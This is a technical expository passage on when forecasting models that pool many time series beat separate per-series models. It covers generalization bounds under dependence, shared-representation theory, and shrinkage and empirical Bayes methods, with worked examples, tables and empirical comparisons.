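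We can adapt Proposition 2 to dependent observations with an inequality by Svante Janson, reviewed in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (Zhang and Amini, 2022). It uses a graph with one point for each observation and a line between any two that depend on each other. Janson's inequality has the same form as Hoeffding's, except that the exponent is divided by the graph's fractional chromatic number. This is roughly the number of groups we need if no group may contain two dependent observations. If every product shares the monthly shocks, the 1,000 observations from any one month must all go into different groups, so the number is 1,000 and the effective sample shrinks from 50,000 to 50.

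Unlike the global model's bound, the bound for the local models gets only slightly worse. We can bound each local model separately using only its own 50 observations, then apply the union bound across the products, which does not require the products to be independent. With three parameters per model, the resulting bound is 1.20. The table compares it with the global model's bound, including an intermediate case in which the retailer has 20 departments of 50 products and each shock affects only one department.

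| Products that share shocks | Effective observations | Bound for 25 global parameters | Global parameters at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 0.11 | about 3,200 |
| Those in the same department | 1,000 | 0.75 | about 65 |
| All | 50 | 3.3 | about 3 |

In the last row, the budget shrinks to about the size of one local model. This is a worst case, because the graph treats slight dependence the same as perfect dependence. The correlation formula gives a less pessimistic estimate, but it measures how much an average varies, not the worst error a learning method could make after searching a large class.

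Kuznetsov and Mariet (2018), in *Foundations of Sequence-to-Sequence Modeling for Time Series*, found the same kind of loss in the theory that Proposition 2 builds on. They mainly studied a method that takes one training example from each series, pairing its history with its last value. To handle correlation, they divide m series into k collections so that the series within each collection are nearly independent, which reduces the effective sample size from m to m/k. They conclude that separate models are preferable when the series are strongly correlated or few relative to their length.

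They also analyzed what they call a hybrid model, which is trained on windows from every series and is therefore global in the sense used here. Its bound is the smaller of two quantities. One falls as the number of weakly dependent series grows, and the other falls as the series get longer, whether or not they depend on each other. Strong correlation between series can thus remove the benefit of having many of them, but a global model can still generalize well if the series are long. Both quantities include a penalty for change in the process over time, which Proposition 2 does not separate from N.

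### Newer results for dependent data

Most of the theory since 2024 deals with dependence within a series. Wu and colleagues prove a bound for pretraining a transformer on n series. They measure dependence with a coefficient α, the largest total influence that the rest of a series has on any one observation. It is zero for independent observations, and the theorem requires the dependence to be fairly weak. The excess error over the best transformer in the class shrinks in proportion to

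1/(1 − α) · 1/√n.

An α of 0.4 makes the term about 1.7 times as large as it would be for independent observations. This explicit penalty replaces the vague "effective" length, but the bound does not improve as the series get longer. The bound also requires the n series to be drawn independently of each other, so it still does not cover series with shared shocks.

Shao and Wu (2025), in *Sharper Concentration Inequalities for Multi-Graph Dependent Variables*, study multi-task learning when a dependency graph links the examples within each task. They improve the bound from order 1/√n to order (log n)/n, where n is the number of training samples. For 50,000 samples, ignoring constants, the change is from about 0.0045 to 0.0002. Their method benefits from functions whose losses vary little, whereas Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable losses possible. *Guarantees for Nonlinear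 Representation Learning* (2024) shows that some multi-task bounds keep the same rate as for independent data when dependence within each task fades over time. Neither result covers dependence between tasks.

*Inference for Forecasting Accuracy* (Kutta, Schumann and Dette, 2025) studies linear regression when the series may depend on each other. It shows that, for K series of length T, estimation noise adds an error of order 1/T to the forecasts of separate regressions and 1/(KT) to those of a pooled one. So pooling still reduces this error by a factor of about K if the dependence is weak enough. Forcing different series to share coefficients can also add bias, which these rates do not include.

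However, their conditions are restrictive for forecasting. Dependence between series must decay quickly as they get further apart in the ordering of the data, which rules out a shock that hits every series at once. The inputs must also be independent of the noise. An autoregressive model violates this condition because its inputs are past values of the series, which contain past noise. Kutta and colleagues expect similar results under weak dependence between inputs and noise, but do not prove them.

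*When Does N Buy Precision?* (2026), an econometrics paper, confirms the limit in the last row of the table for shocks common to all series. It studies how individual units, such as firms or households, respond to economy-wide shocks. Part of the estimation error shrinks as the number of units grows. Another part, caused by later economy-wide shocks, shrinks only with the square root of the number of periods, however many units there are.

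Barendse and Cheng (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion about models that pool thousands of stocks to predict returns. If the dependence between stocks is unrestricted, the independent units are the dates, not the individual returns. They call pooling "no panacea" and give as a second reason that some inputs are common to all stocks. An interest rate has one value per month, so adding stocks does not give the model more interest rates to learn from. They need valid confidence intervals for a portfolio's performance, which is a stricter standard than a forecaster's, but the same limitation applies to a retailer whose global model uses economic indicators as inputs.

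### Complex patterns or less overfitting?

Researchers disagree about why global models do well in practice. One view is that global models capture complex patterns that many series share and simple local models cannot represent. Montero-Manso and Hyndman attribute this view to Salinas and colleagues, who built DeepAR, and to forecasters at Uber. Hewamalage and colleagues similarly emphasize the information a model can gain by learning across series. Montero-Manso and Hyndman argue instead that local models can usually represent the patterns well enough, and that global models forecast better mainly because they overfit less.

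They tested this on the M1, M3 and M4 competition data and a collection of tourism series. For each method, they compared the average in-sample MASE with the MASE of forecasts one step beyond the fitting period. They used one-step forecasts because fitting minimizes one-step errors, so both numbers measure one-step accuracy. The local methods were ARIMA, exponential smoothing and the theta method, which had all performed well in earlier competitions. The global methods were a linear model and a neural network with thousands of parameters.

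The local methods tended to fit the past better than the global models, but their errors grew more on new data. The global linear model's errors grew least, as the bounds would predict for the simplest model in the comparison, and even the neural network's errors grew less than those of the local methods. This suggests that the local models were overfitting, since we would expect models too simple for the data to fit the past worse than the global models.

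This is good but not conclusive evidence that overfitting matters. A local model could miss a complex pattern and still have a low in-sample error by fitting noise. Some of the gap may also reflect changes in the series after the fitting period, but these changes affect local and global models alike, so they are less likely to explain the difference between them.

Simulations partly support the other view. In *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020), the advantage of complex global models grew with the complexity of the patterns in the series. These patterns included several nonlinear processes, such as the chaotic logistic map, in which a simple equation produces erratic behavior. But when the true process was known and a single series was long enough, the local model closest to that process beat all the others. Learning a complex pattern therefore requires enough data to estimate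 a complex model, which can come from one long series or, if each series is short, from pooling many.

The two explanations are compatible, because pooling reduces overfitting and so makes it possible to fit complex patterns where they exist. But complex patterns alone don't easily explain the success of the 25-parameter linear model on the M1 data. Its advantage seems to come from using hundreds of series at once to estimate a fairly simple rule with a longer memory than any one series could support.

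## What is gained by sharing only part of the model?

A model can share most of its parameters across series and keep a few for each one. Caruana's networks did this with shared features and a separate head for each task. Every series helps to fit the shared part, so less data is needed from each as the collection grows, but each head learns only from its own series. Theorists have analyzed this trade-off since 1995, first for independent examples and later for time series.

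### Examples needed per task

*Learning Internal Representations* (Baxter, 1995) assumes that tasks come from an environment, a set of possible tasks with a probability distribution over them. The learner receives m examples of each of n tasks drawn from this environment. For the retailer, the environment might be all the products it could stock, and the learner might receive m = 50 rows of data for each of n = 1,000 products. The learner chooses one representation for all the tasks and a separate head for each.

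We can find out how many examples this takes by counting functions, as we did for Proposition 2. Suppose there are |F| possible representations and |G| possible heads. The learner picks a representation once and a head n times, so it chooses among |F| · |G|ⁿ combinations, and the logarithm of that number is log|F| + n log|G|. If we divide by 2nm and leave out the small confidence term, the upper bound on the generalisation gap is

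√[ (log|G| + log|F|/n) / 2m ].

To keep this bound at a fixed level, m must be proportional to log|G| + log|F|/n. Baxter's theorem has the same form. The number of examples needed per task is of order

a + b/n,

where a is the cost of the head and b is the cost of the representation. A learner that treats each task separately needs of order a + b. Baxter's proof also covers infinite classes, such as networks with real-valued weights. Instead of the number of functions, it uses a covering number, which is how many functions it takes to have one close to every member of the class.

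In a second paper, *Learning Model Bias* (1995), Baxter expressed the advantage as a ratio. If the representation has W_R weights and each head has W_O, then b is roughly proportional to W_R and a to W_O. Dividing the examples needed for separate learning by those needed for joint learning gives

gain = (W_O + W_R) / (W_O + W_R/n).

With 10 weights in each head, 990 in the representation and 100 tasks, the gain is 1,000/19.9, or about 50, so joint learning needs about one-fiftieth as many examples of each task. The table shows the gain for other ways of dividing 1,000 weights.

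| Weights in each head | Shared weights | Gain with 10 tasks | Gain with 100 tasks | Gain with 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 990 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 500 | 500 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the number of tasks grows, the gain approaches (W_O + W_R)/W_O. With ten weights in each head, the gain therefore cannot exceed 100, however many tasks there are. Sharing half the weights can at most halve the data requirement.

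A purely global model has W_O = 0, because all the series share its output layer and that layer's weights count toward W_R. The gain is then the full factor n.

### When a separate head is worth its cost

A purely global model gets the full factor but cannot fit each task separately. This matters a lot for the collection of drifting and zigzagging series, where the best shared function with a window of one had an expected squared error of 5.26 s². Estimating a separate coefficient for each series from 50 observations gives an expected squared error of about 1.02 s², because estimation adds only about s²/50 to the minimum error of s².

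Giving each series a separate head can also increase the error. If the two coefficients are 0.5 and 0.6, a single shared coefficient raises the error by only about 0.4%, while estimating one for each series from 50 observations raises it by about 2%. Separate coefficients reduce the error only when each series has more than about 280 observations.

In the retailer example, the bound on the gap rises quickly as heads gain parameters. With all 25 parameters shared, the bound was 0.11. If one of the 25 is specific to each product, the bound rises to 0.67, because the retailer must estimate 1,000 copies of that weight from 50 observations each. With two specific weights, it rises to 0.95. These worst-case figures are still loose, but they explain why practical designs keep the series-specific part small.

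The comparison so far is between two upper bounds. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000), Baxter's fullest treatment, also contains a lower bound for tasks with yes-or-no answers. For some distributions of the data, the number of examples per task that any learner using such a network needs has the same form as the upper bound, up to a logarithmic factor. So the gain is real, at least in the worst case, and not an artefact of the proof. As with Proposition 2, though, a small gap is of little use if no representation in the class suits most of the tasks.

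### Training tasks and new tasks

A shared representation can improve forecasts for the series in the training collection, or make it easier to learn a head for a new series. The requirement of a + b/n examples covers the training tasks. To guarantee good results on new tasks from the same environment, Baxter also needed on the order of b training tasks. A new task then takes only about a examples. In the example with 990 shared weights, the learner would need roughly 1,000 training tasks. A new task would then require only enough data for ten weights instead of 1,000.

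An experiment in *Learning Model Bias* illustrates why one task is not enough to learn a good representation. The inputs were strings of ten bits containing between one and four ones, and the correct answer in every task depended only on the number of ones. A network trained on 131 examples of a single task generalised perfectly on that task, but its representation did not distinguish inputs with two, three and four ones, because the task did not require that distinction. A network trained on 13 tasks, with only 31 examples of each, learned a representation that separated all four groups.

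Baxter thought the required number of training tasks was very pessimistic. In his earlier work with Peter Bartlett, a network with several hundred thousand weights learned features from 400 Japanese characters good enough to classify about 2,600 others. The guarantee for new tasks also covers only their average error. If that average is 0.05, up to a quarter of the new tasks could still have an error of 0.2 or more.

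*The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015) gives sharper bounds for both cases. They limit excess error, the gap between the learner's expected error and the lowest that any available representation and heads could achieve. They remove a logarithmic factor from Baxter's bounds and do not depend on the number of inputs. For many common classes, the bounds have the following orders, with n tasks and m examples of each.

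| Tasks on which the model is used | Error from learning the representation | Error from learning the head |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 1/√(nm) | 1/√m |
| New tasks | 1/√n | 1/√m |

For the retailer, ignoring constants, the representation contributes about 0.004 on the training products and 0.03 on new ones, and the head contributes 0.14 on both. The constants depend on the complexity of each part, so a large representation can still contribute more than a small head.

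More data per task does not reduce the representation's error on new tasks. To see why, suppose that each product sells the same number of units every month, but that number differs between products. Fifty months of sales then contain no more information than one month, so the retailer effectively has 1,000 observations, one per product.

For linear features and a very large number of tasks, Maurer and colleagues' bound for joint learning is √(r/d) times the standard bound for separate learning. Here r is the number of shared features and d is the effective dimension of the inputs, which is their total variance divided by their variance in the most variable direction. Joint learning therefore has little advantage when d is close to r.

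This matters for forecasting because neighbouring values in a window are often similar. For a series with a coefficient of 0.9, a window of twelve values has an effective dimension of only about 1.4. By this measure, compressing the window into even two shared features would bring no benefit. Compression can help more when the values are less strongly correlated.

For one problem, noiseless yes-or-no classification by a linear rule, Maurer and colleagues compared joint learning with a lower bound on the error of separate learning. When there are many inputs and each task has half as many examples as inputs, any separate learning method whose results do not depend on the choice of coordinates misclassifies at least about 22% of new cases. If all the rules lie in a small shared subspace and there are enough tasks, the error of joint learning depends instead on the ratio of shared features to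 examples per task, and can be much lower.

### Odd tasks and hard computations

Like Proposition 2, these guarantees for the training tasks cover only the average error. *Multitask Learning via Shared Features* (Bairaktari, Blanc and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which all tasks but one depend on a single feature, and the last depends on several others. Only that task's own data can show which features it needs, so it requires as many examples as it would alone. If 999 of the retailer's products followed last month's sales and one followed a holiday that moves from year to year, the shared representation would do little to improve forecasts for that one product.

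The theorems of Baxter and of Maurer and colleagues also assume that the learner can find the best representation and heads, which may be difficult even with enough data. Bairaktari and colleagues construct problems in which a few examples are enough in principle, but every fast algorithm needs far more under a plausible assumption about computational complexity. Even with linear features, the joint fit is a matrix factorisation, because the heads multiply the features and both must be learned. *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation* (2026) describes the general question of when such problems are solvable as largely open.

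### Linear systems with shared building blocks

Modi, Faradonbeh and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Learning of Linear Time-Invariant Dynamical Systems*, applied the idea to time series. They considered M systems, each with d variables that they observed over T time steps. A system could be a US state, with d economic indicators. Each system follows

xᵢ(t+1) = Aᵢ xᵢ(t) + noise,

where the d × d transition matrix Aᵢ determines how every variable affects every other one a step later. The model is thus multivariate within a state and pools data across states. The systems are related because each transition matrix combines the same k basis matrices:

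Aᵢ = βᵢ₁W₁ + βᵢ₂W₂ + … + βᵢₖWₖ.

All series share the basis matrices W, and each series has its own k coefficients β. Both are unknown, so the method estimates them together by minimising the squared one-step forecast error over all systems.

We can read the error rates off the number of parameters. A separate fit has to estimate the d² entries of one matrix from T observations, so the squared error of the estimated matrix, summed over its entries, is of order

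d²/T.

In the joint fit, each system has k coefficients of its own. The k basis matrices have d²k entries, and all M systems contribute data for estimating them. The average squared error per system is of order

k/T + d²k/(MT).

Here k/T is the error term for the coefficients, which are estimated separately for each system from its own T observations. The error term for the basis is d²k/(MT), because the basis is estimated from all MT observations. Apart from the division by T, the sum of the two terms is Baxter's a + b/n, with a = k, b = d²k and n = M. The baseline is different because a separate learner doesn't need a basis, so it estimates d² parameters rather than a + b.

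Joint estimation therefore has the better rate when k + d²k/M is smaller than d², or equivalently when

k/d² + k/M < 1.

Both fractions are positive, so k must be smaller than d² and smaller than M. If k were equal to d², the basis could produce any d × d matrix, so assuming a common basis would not restrict the systems at all. Each system could have its own basis matrix if k were equal to M, and the systems would not need to share any.

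Modi and colleagues chose d = 25, k = 10 and T = 200 for their simulations. The rates, ignoring constants and logarithms, are as follows.

| Estimation | Cost of coefficients | Cost of basis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | – | – | 3.1 |
| Joint, 10 systems | 0.05 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Joint, 20 systems | 0.05 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Joint, 50 systems | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Joint, 200 systems | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.2 |

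With ten systems, the joint rate is slightly worse than the separate one. With 200 systems, it is about 15 times better, and most of the remaining error comes from estimating the basis. The gain could rise to a factor of 62.5 with an unlimited number of systems, because each system would then have only ten coefficients to estimate instead of 625 entries.

Modi and colleagues simulated between 1 and 200 systems using random basis matrices and coefficients. The joint estimator improved on separate least squares as the theory predicts, both when shocks fade and when some persist forever. This is a favourable test, because the systems really did share a basis and the estimator was given its size, k. In practice, a forecaster would have to choose k. The researchers tested a way to do this on 50 simulated systems, increasing k until the forecast error on held-out data stopped falling sharply. In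 all ten runs, this gave the true value of ten or slightly more. Setting k too high did little harm, but setting it too low could increase the error.

### Persistent shocks

In ordinary regression with independent data, the inputs do not depend on the coefficients being estimated. In a time series, the inputs are earlier values of the series, so the transition matrix also determines their size and variation. Modi and colleagues show that the rates in k/T and d²k/(MT) still hold despite this dependence, but their full bound multiplies both by logarithmic factors. These factors grow with κ, a bound on the ratio between the largest and smallest variation in the inputs across directions and systems.

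If shocks fade in every system, κ does not grow with the series length T. In a system with a unit root, some shocks never fade. The simplest example is a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus noise. Its values spread out over time, so κ grows as a power of T. When the shared basis is exactly right, this growth usually has a modest effect on joint estimation, because only the logarithm of κ enters the bound. The effect can be severe when systems deviate from the basis.

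The more serious problem comes from chains of variables that feed into one another, as when a product's sales accumulate a trend and the trend accumulates shocks. These chains, which are large Jordan blocks in linear algebra, can make κ grow exponentially with their length, so log κ can be as large as d. If the length of the longest chain also varies a lot between systems, joint estimation needs more shared structure, and the conditions for an improvement become k ≤ d and kd ≤ M. With d = 25 and k = 10, that would mean at least 250 systems instead of a few more than ten. With independent data, joint estimation improves the rate whenever k is below both d² and M.

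### Nonlinear features from dependent data

Real forecasting networks learn nonlinear features, which the shared-basis model does not cover. *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* extends the theory to a nonlinear representation with r features and a linear head for each task. It assumes that some representation in the class is exactly right, apart from noise. For a single output, the excess error on a new task with m observations is then of order

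(r + C/n) / m,

where C measures the complexity of the representation class and n is again the number of training tasks, each also with m observations. This is a + b/n once more. The error falls as 1/m, which is faster than the 1/√m of Maurer and colleagues, who did not assume that a correct representation exists.

Earlier proofs for nonlinear representations assumed that the inputs have the same distribution in every task. Forecasting almost always violates this assumption. For example, with the same noise, a series with a coefficient of 0.9 has about four times the variance of one with a coefficient of 0.5. The new result allows the distributions to differ.

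The new result also uses data more efficiently when observations are dependent over time. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the standard method, which divides a series into nearly independent blocks and uses the number of blocks as the sample size. If 50 observations make ten blocks, an error rate of r/50, where r is the number of features, becomes r/10. The new result keeps the independent-data rate of r/50, and dependence only raises the minimum series length for which the bound holds. With many tasks, this minimum is proportional to r. Most earlier results required it to be proportional to the number of inputs, which undermines the purpose of pooling short series.

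In this result, all nm observations reduce the representation's error on a new task, whereas in the bound of Maurer and colleagues only the number of tasks did. The difference comes from an additional assumption, task diversity. The new task's head must be a combination of the training tasks' heads, and its inputs must overlap with those of the training tasks. For example, if none of the retailer's training products is seasonal, the model cannot learn a seasonal feature from them, however much data there is.

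An experiment tested the prediction on pole-balancing carts with different masses and pole lengths. The networks learned to imitate expert controllers from camera images. All the experts located the pole and cart in the images in the same way, but each used its own linear controller. When only a few demonstrations of a new cart were available, a network that reused the shared features and fitted just its last layer did better than one trained from scratch. The benefit of additional demonstrations soon levelled off once the new cart had more of them than each training cart, as the theory predicts, because errors in the shared features then limit performance.

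This theory does not yet cover shocks that affect many series at once. *The Geometry of Multitask Learning* (2026) derives sharp rates for learning a shared subspace, but assumes independent samples both within and across tasks. *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks* (2026) allows dependence between tasks, but defines how they are related without using a shared representation. The correlation formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how much such shocks reduce the gain from sharing. With a correlation of 0.1 between products in the same month, 1,000 products provide about as much information for learning the shared part as ten independent ones. In the example with ten weights in each head, the gain would fall from 91 to about 9.

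## How different can series be before pooling costs more than it saves?

Pooling replaces many noisy estimates with one steadier estimate, which may not be exactly right for any of the series. Whether this lowers the error depends on how much the series differ and how noisy their separate estimates are. For models with a single coefficient, simple algebra gives the exact break-even point.

### The break-even point

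Suppose each series has its own coefficient, and these coefficients have variance τ² across series. A local estimate is unbiased and has sampling variance v, so its expected squared error is v.

The simplest pooled estimate is the average of the K local ones. Averaging cuts the sampling variance to v/K, but the result now estimates the average coefficient instead of the coefficient of any one series. The expected squared distance between one coefficient and the average of all K is (1 − 1/K)τ². The expected squared errors are therefore

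Local: v

Pooled: (1 − 1/K)τ² + v/K

If we subtract the pooled error from the local one, we get

(1 − 1/K)(v − τ²).

Pooling beats separate models exactly when τ² is smaller than v. The number of series affects only the size of the difference. A larger collection gives a global model a larger complexity budget, which helps by allowing a more complex shared function. That doesn't change the condition here, because the shared function always has one coefficient.

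In a first-order (one-lag) autoregression with coefficient φ, the least-squares estimate of φ from T observations has a variance v of about (1 − φ²)/T, which is 0.75/T when φ is 0.5. With 50 observations, v is 0.015, so pooling is more accurate if the standard deviation of φ across series is below about 0.12. With 500 observations, the limit falls to about 0.04. Longer series favor local models because v shrinks with more data, while τ², which measures real differences between series, does not.

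The same rule gives the earlier threshold of about 280 observations for coefficients of 0.5 and 0.6, whose standard deviation is 0.05.

The effect on forecasts is smaller than it might seem from these figures. The added forecast error is the coefficient's squared error multiplied by the variance of the series. With 50 observations, pooling coefficients that have a standard deviation of 0.2 adds error equal to about 5% of the noise variance, while local estimation adds 2%.

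Real coefficients can differ by more than that. Pesaran and Yang (2023), in *Heterogeneous Autoregressions in Short T Panel Data Models*, estimated how strongly people's earnings persist from year to year in a US household survey. The persistence coefficient had a variance of 0.100 (standard deviation 0.32) in data for 1991–1995 and 0.129 (standard deviation 0.36) for 1986–1995. With average persistence of around 0.65, the formula gives a break-even point of only five or six annual observations. The true figure is probably higher, because the formula is unreliable for such short series and each person's model also needs its own intercept and trend.

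### Why a test for equal coefficients is the wrong test

Economists often decide whether to pool series by testing if their coefficients are all equal. Kutta and colleagues argue that these tests are too sensitive when there are many series, because they detect differences too small to matter for forecasting.

For example, suppose 1,000 series have 50 observations each and coefficients with a standard deviation of 0.05. If all the coefficients were equal, the local estimates would have a variance of 0.015. Their variance is instead about 0.0175, which is well over three standard errors higher, so a test would reject equality. Yet the pooled estimate has a squared error of about 0.0025, one-sixth of the local error.

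Kutta and colleagues instead construct a confidence interval for the difference between the local and pooled forecast errors. They focus on coefficients that differ by roughly 1/√T, where it is hardest to choose between local and pooled models. The break-even point above scales the same way, since √v is also proportional to 1/√T.

### Shrinking toward the average

A forecaster can also choose something between the two estimates:

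average + w × (local estimate − average).

Setting w to zero gives the pooled estimate, and setting it to one gives the local estimate. In a large collection, the expected squared error is

w²v + (1 − w)²τ².

This is lowest when w = τ²/(τ² + v), where it equals τ²v/(τ² + v). This minimum is always smaller than both τ² and v. Statisticians call this method shrinkage, or partial pooling, because it pulls each local estimate toward the average for the collection. The pull is stronger when the local estimates are noisy or the series are alike. The table gives the errors for a large collection with a mean coefficient of 0.5.

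| Standard deviation of coefficients | Observations per series | Pooled error | Local error | Error with shrinkage | Weight on local estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.0025 | 0.015 | 0.0021 | 0.14 |
| 0.12 | 50 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 0.040 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 0.040 | 0.0015 | 0.0014 | 0.96 |

Shrinkage helps most when the pooled and local estimates are about equally accurate, and it then halves the error of either. When one is much more accurate, the combined estimate stays close to it and is only slightly more accurate.

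These are averages, and shrinkage can make the estimate worse for an unusual series. It beats the local estimate only when a series' coefficient is within √(2τ² + v) of the mean. If the coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.2 and each series has 50 observations, that limit is about 0.31. If the coefficients are also normally distributed, about 12% of series lie beyond it. The pooled estimate is worse than the local one for about 54% of all series.

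### James–Stein estimation and empirical Bayes

The best weight depends on τ², which the forecaster does not know and must estimate. The local estimates differ both because the coefficients differ and because of sampling error, so their variance across series is about τ² + v. Subtracting v gives an estimate of τ². This approach, called empirical Bayes, treats the coefficients as draws from a common distribution, as a Bayesian would, but estimates that distribution from the collection of series.

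In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein proved a surprising result about this kind of estimator. When someone estimates at least three unrelated quantities with normally distributed errors of known variance, shrinking all the estimates toward a fixed point gives a lower expected total squared error than leaving them alone, whatever the true values are. A later version shrinks toward the average and needs at least four quantities. Its weight is

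w = 1 − (K − 3)v/S,

where S is the sum of the squared distances between the local estimates and their average. In a large collection, S is about K(τ² + v), so the weight is close to τ²/(τ² + v), the best weight found above. The guarantee does not require the coefficients to be similar or to follow any particular distribution. If they are very different, S is large and the estimator hardly shrinks at all.

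With very short series, τ² is hard to estimate. In simulations by Pesaran and Yang with 100 series of five observations each, their estimate of the variance was often negative, which is impossible for a true variance. Negative estimates were much rarer with ten observations per series and at least 1,000 series.

### Forecasting models with several predictors

Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2026), in *Forecasting with panel data*, extend the comparison to linear models with several predictors, which can include past values of the series. For a large number of series of length T, they show that the average squared forecast errors are approximately

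Local: noise variance + h/T

Pooled: noise variance + Δ

Here h/T is the error added by estimating each series separately, and Δ is the error added by ignoring the differences between them. With one predictor whose size is unrelated to the coefficients, h/T is v times the average square of the predictor, and Δ is τ² times the same average. Pooling is more accurate when Δ is below h/T. As the series get longer, h/T goes to zero, but Δ does not, no matter how many series there are.

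The estimation error of separate models and the error from pooling series that differ both depend on the predictors' values at the time of the forecast. In a model with an intercept and one outside predictor, h is about twice as large when the predictor is one standard deviation from its mean as when it is at its mean, because an error in the slope then has a larger effect on the forecast. Real differences in slope between series also have a larger effect then, so unusual conditions do not always favor pooling.

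Pesaran and colleagues also derive the best way to combine the two forecasts. In the simplest case, where the predictors are unrelated to past noise, the weight on the local forecast is

Δ / (Δ + h/T),

which has the same form as the shrinkage weight. They use one weight for all the series, so that the whole collection helps to estimate it. They also test a version with a separate weight for each series, and an empirical Bayes method that shrinks the coefficients themselves.

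Their empirical Bayes method uses the variance of the local estimates without subtracting v, so with one coefficient, its weight on the local estimate never falls much below one-half. This makes little difference when the series do differ. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.2 and 50 observations, the weight would be 0.79 instead of 0.73, and the error would still be 0.011. But if all the coefficients were equal, the method would leave about a quarter of the local error, while pooling would remove nearly all of it.

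### When persistent series dominate the pool

The pooled estimate so far has been a plain average of the local ones. Stacking all the series into one regression gives a different estimate if the coefficients are related to the size of the predictors. Pesaran and colleagues call this correlated heterogeneity. It is almost unavoidable in autoregressions because more persistent series vary more. A series with a coefficient of 0.9 has about four times as much influence on the pooled coefficient as one with 0.5.

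They calculate the effect for coefficients spread evenly over an interval of width one. The table gives their figures for the cost of pooling, Δ, and the pooled coefficient that their formulas imply for a very large collection of series.

| Range of coefficients | Mean coefficient | Pooled coefficient | Δ, as a share of noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 to 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 12% |
| −0.05 to 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 16% |
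| −0.01 to 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 21% |

The standard deviation of the coefficients is 0.29 in every row, but the error that pooling adds almost doubles as the coefficients of the most persistent series approach one. So τ² alone does not determine how much error pooling adds.

The pooled coefficient is a biased estimate of the mean coefficient, and adding more series does not remove the bias. The bias helps forecasting, though. In the last row, forecasting every series with the true mean of 0.49 would add about 38% to the noise variance, compared with 21% for the pooled coefficient, because the persistent series vary most and produce the largest errors. If we first divided each series by its own standard deviation, every series would have equal influence and the pooled coefficient would equal the mean.

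Other pooled estimators can err in the opposite direction. Economists with short series often work with changes from one period to the next, which removes differences in level between individuals. Pesaran and Yang prove that the standard estimators based on these changes are biased when coefficients differ across series. One simple version divides the covariance between changes two periods apart by the covariance between consecutive changes. For a single autoregression, this ratio equals the coefficient. For the collection in the last row, their formulas give 0.29, below the mean of 0.49, because consecutive changes are most strongly related in series with low coefficients. Two estimators that both assume a common coefficient would thus give 0.74 and 0.29 for the same collection, even with an unlimited number of series.

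The earnings data show a similar disagreement. Two widely used estimators that assume equal coefficients give persistence of around 0.3 and 0.9. Pesaran and Yang allow for differences between people, and their estimates of average persistence range from 0.57 to 0.73.

### Simulations

Pesaran and colleagues compared the methods on simulated collections of 100 series, where each series depended on its own previous value and one other predictor. They varied the spread of the coefficients and the length of the series, and repeated each experiment 10,000 times.

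The table shows average squared forecast error divided by that of local models, when the predictors are one standard deviation from their means. Values below one mean lower error than local models. The intercepts differ between series in every row, and the coefficient on the other predictor also differs in rows with a nonzero spread.

| Standard deviation of coefficient on previous value | Observations | Pooled | Empirical Bayes | Combination, one weight | Combination, separate weights |
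|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 100 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.14 | 20 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 0.14 | 100 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.29 | 20 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 0.29 | 100 | 1.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The pooled forecasts followed the theory closely. They were best when the series were short and similar, and much worse than local forecasts when the series were long and different. Empirical Bayes and the combinations were never worse than local models on average, although their advantage was small by 100 observations. Making the other predictor's coefficient correlate with that predictor raised the pooled error by a further two or three percentage points in most cases, but barely affected the other methods.

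Models with shared slopes and a separate intercept for each series did well when only the intercepts differed. With 20 observations, their error was about 25% lower than that of local models. When the slopes differed most, it was 39% higher. Giving each series some parameters of its own therefore helps only if those are the parameters that differ between series.

Pooling did better when the predictors were at their means, reducing the error by 14% to 18% with 20 observations, even in the most varied collections. This is probably because a pooled regression on series with different levels puts a large weight on the previous value. If that value is at the series' own mean, the forecast is also close to that mean, which is roughly correct for every series.

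### House prices and consumer prices

Pesaran and colleagues then forecast real house-price growth in 362 US metropolitan areas one quarter ahead, using past growth in each area, in areas within 100 miles, in the region and in the country. They also forecast monthly inflation for 187 components of the US consumer price index, using past inflation and several economic indicators. In both cases, they repeatedly fitted the models to the latest 60 observations, the same length as the retailer's sales records.

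For each method, the table shows the average squared error relative to local models, the share of series on which the method beat the local model, and the share on which it was the worst of the eight methods in the study.

| Method | House prices: error | Better than local | Worst | Consumer prices: error | Better than local | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1 | – | 57% | 1 | – | 44% |
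| Pooled | 0.92 | 61% | 16% | 0.88 | 44% | 40% |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.90 | 94% | 0.3% | 0.89 | 98% | 0% |
| Combination, one weight | 0.92 | 94% | 0% | 0.93 | 73% | 0% |
| Combination, separate weights | 0.92 | 94% | 0.6% | 0.90 | 97% | 0% |

In forecasts of consumer prices, pooling had the lowest average error of any method but was less accurate than local models on more than half of the components. It was significantly better than the local model for 35 components and significantly worse for 60, so its low average must come from large gains on a minority of them. Empirical Bayes had almost the same average error, but was significantly better than the local model for 134 components and significantly worse for none. For someone who needs a reasonable forecast of every component, empirical Bayes is clearly the better choice.

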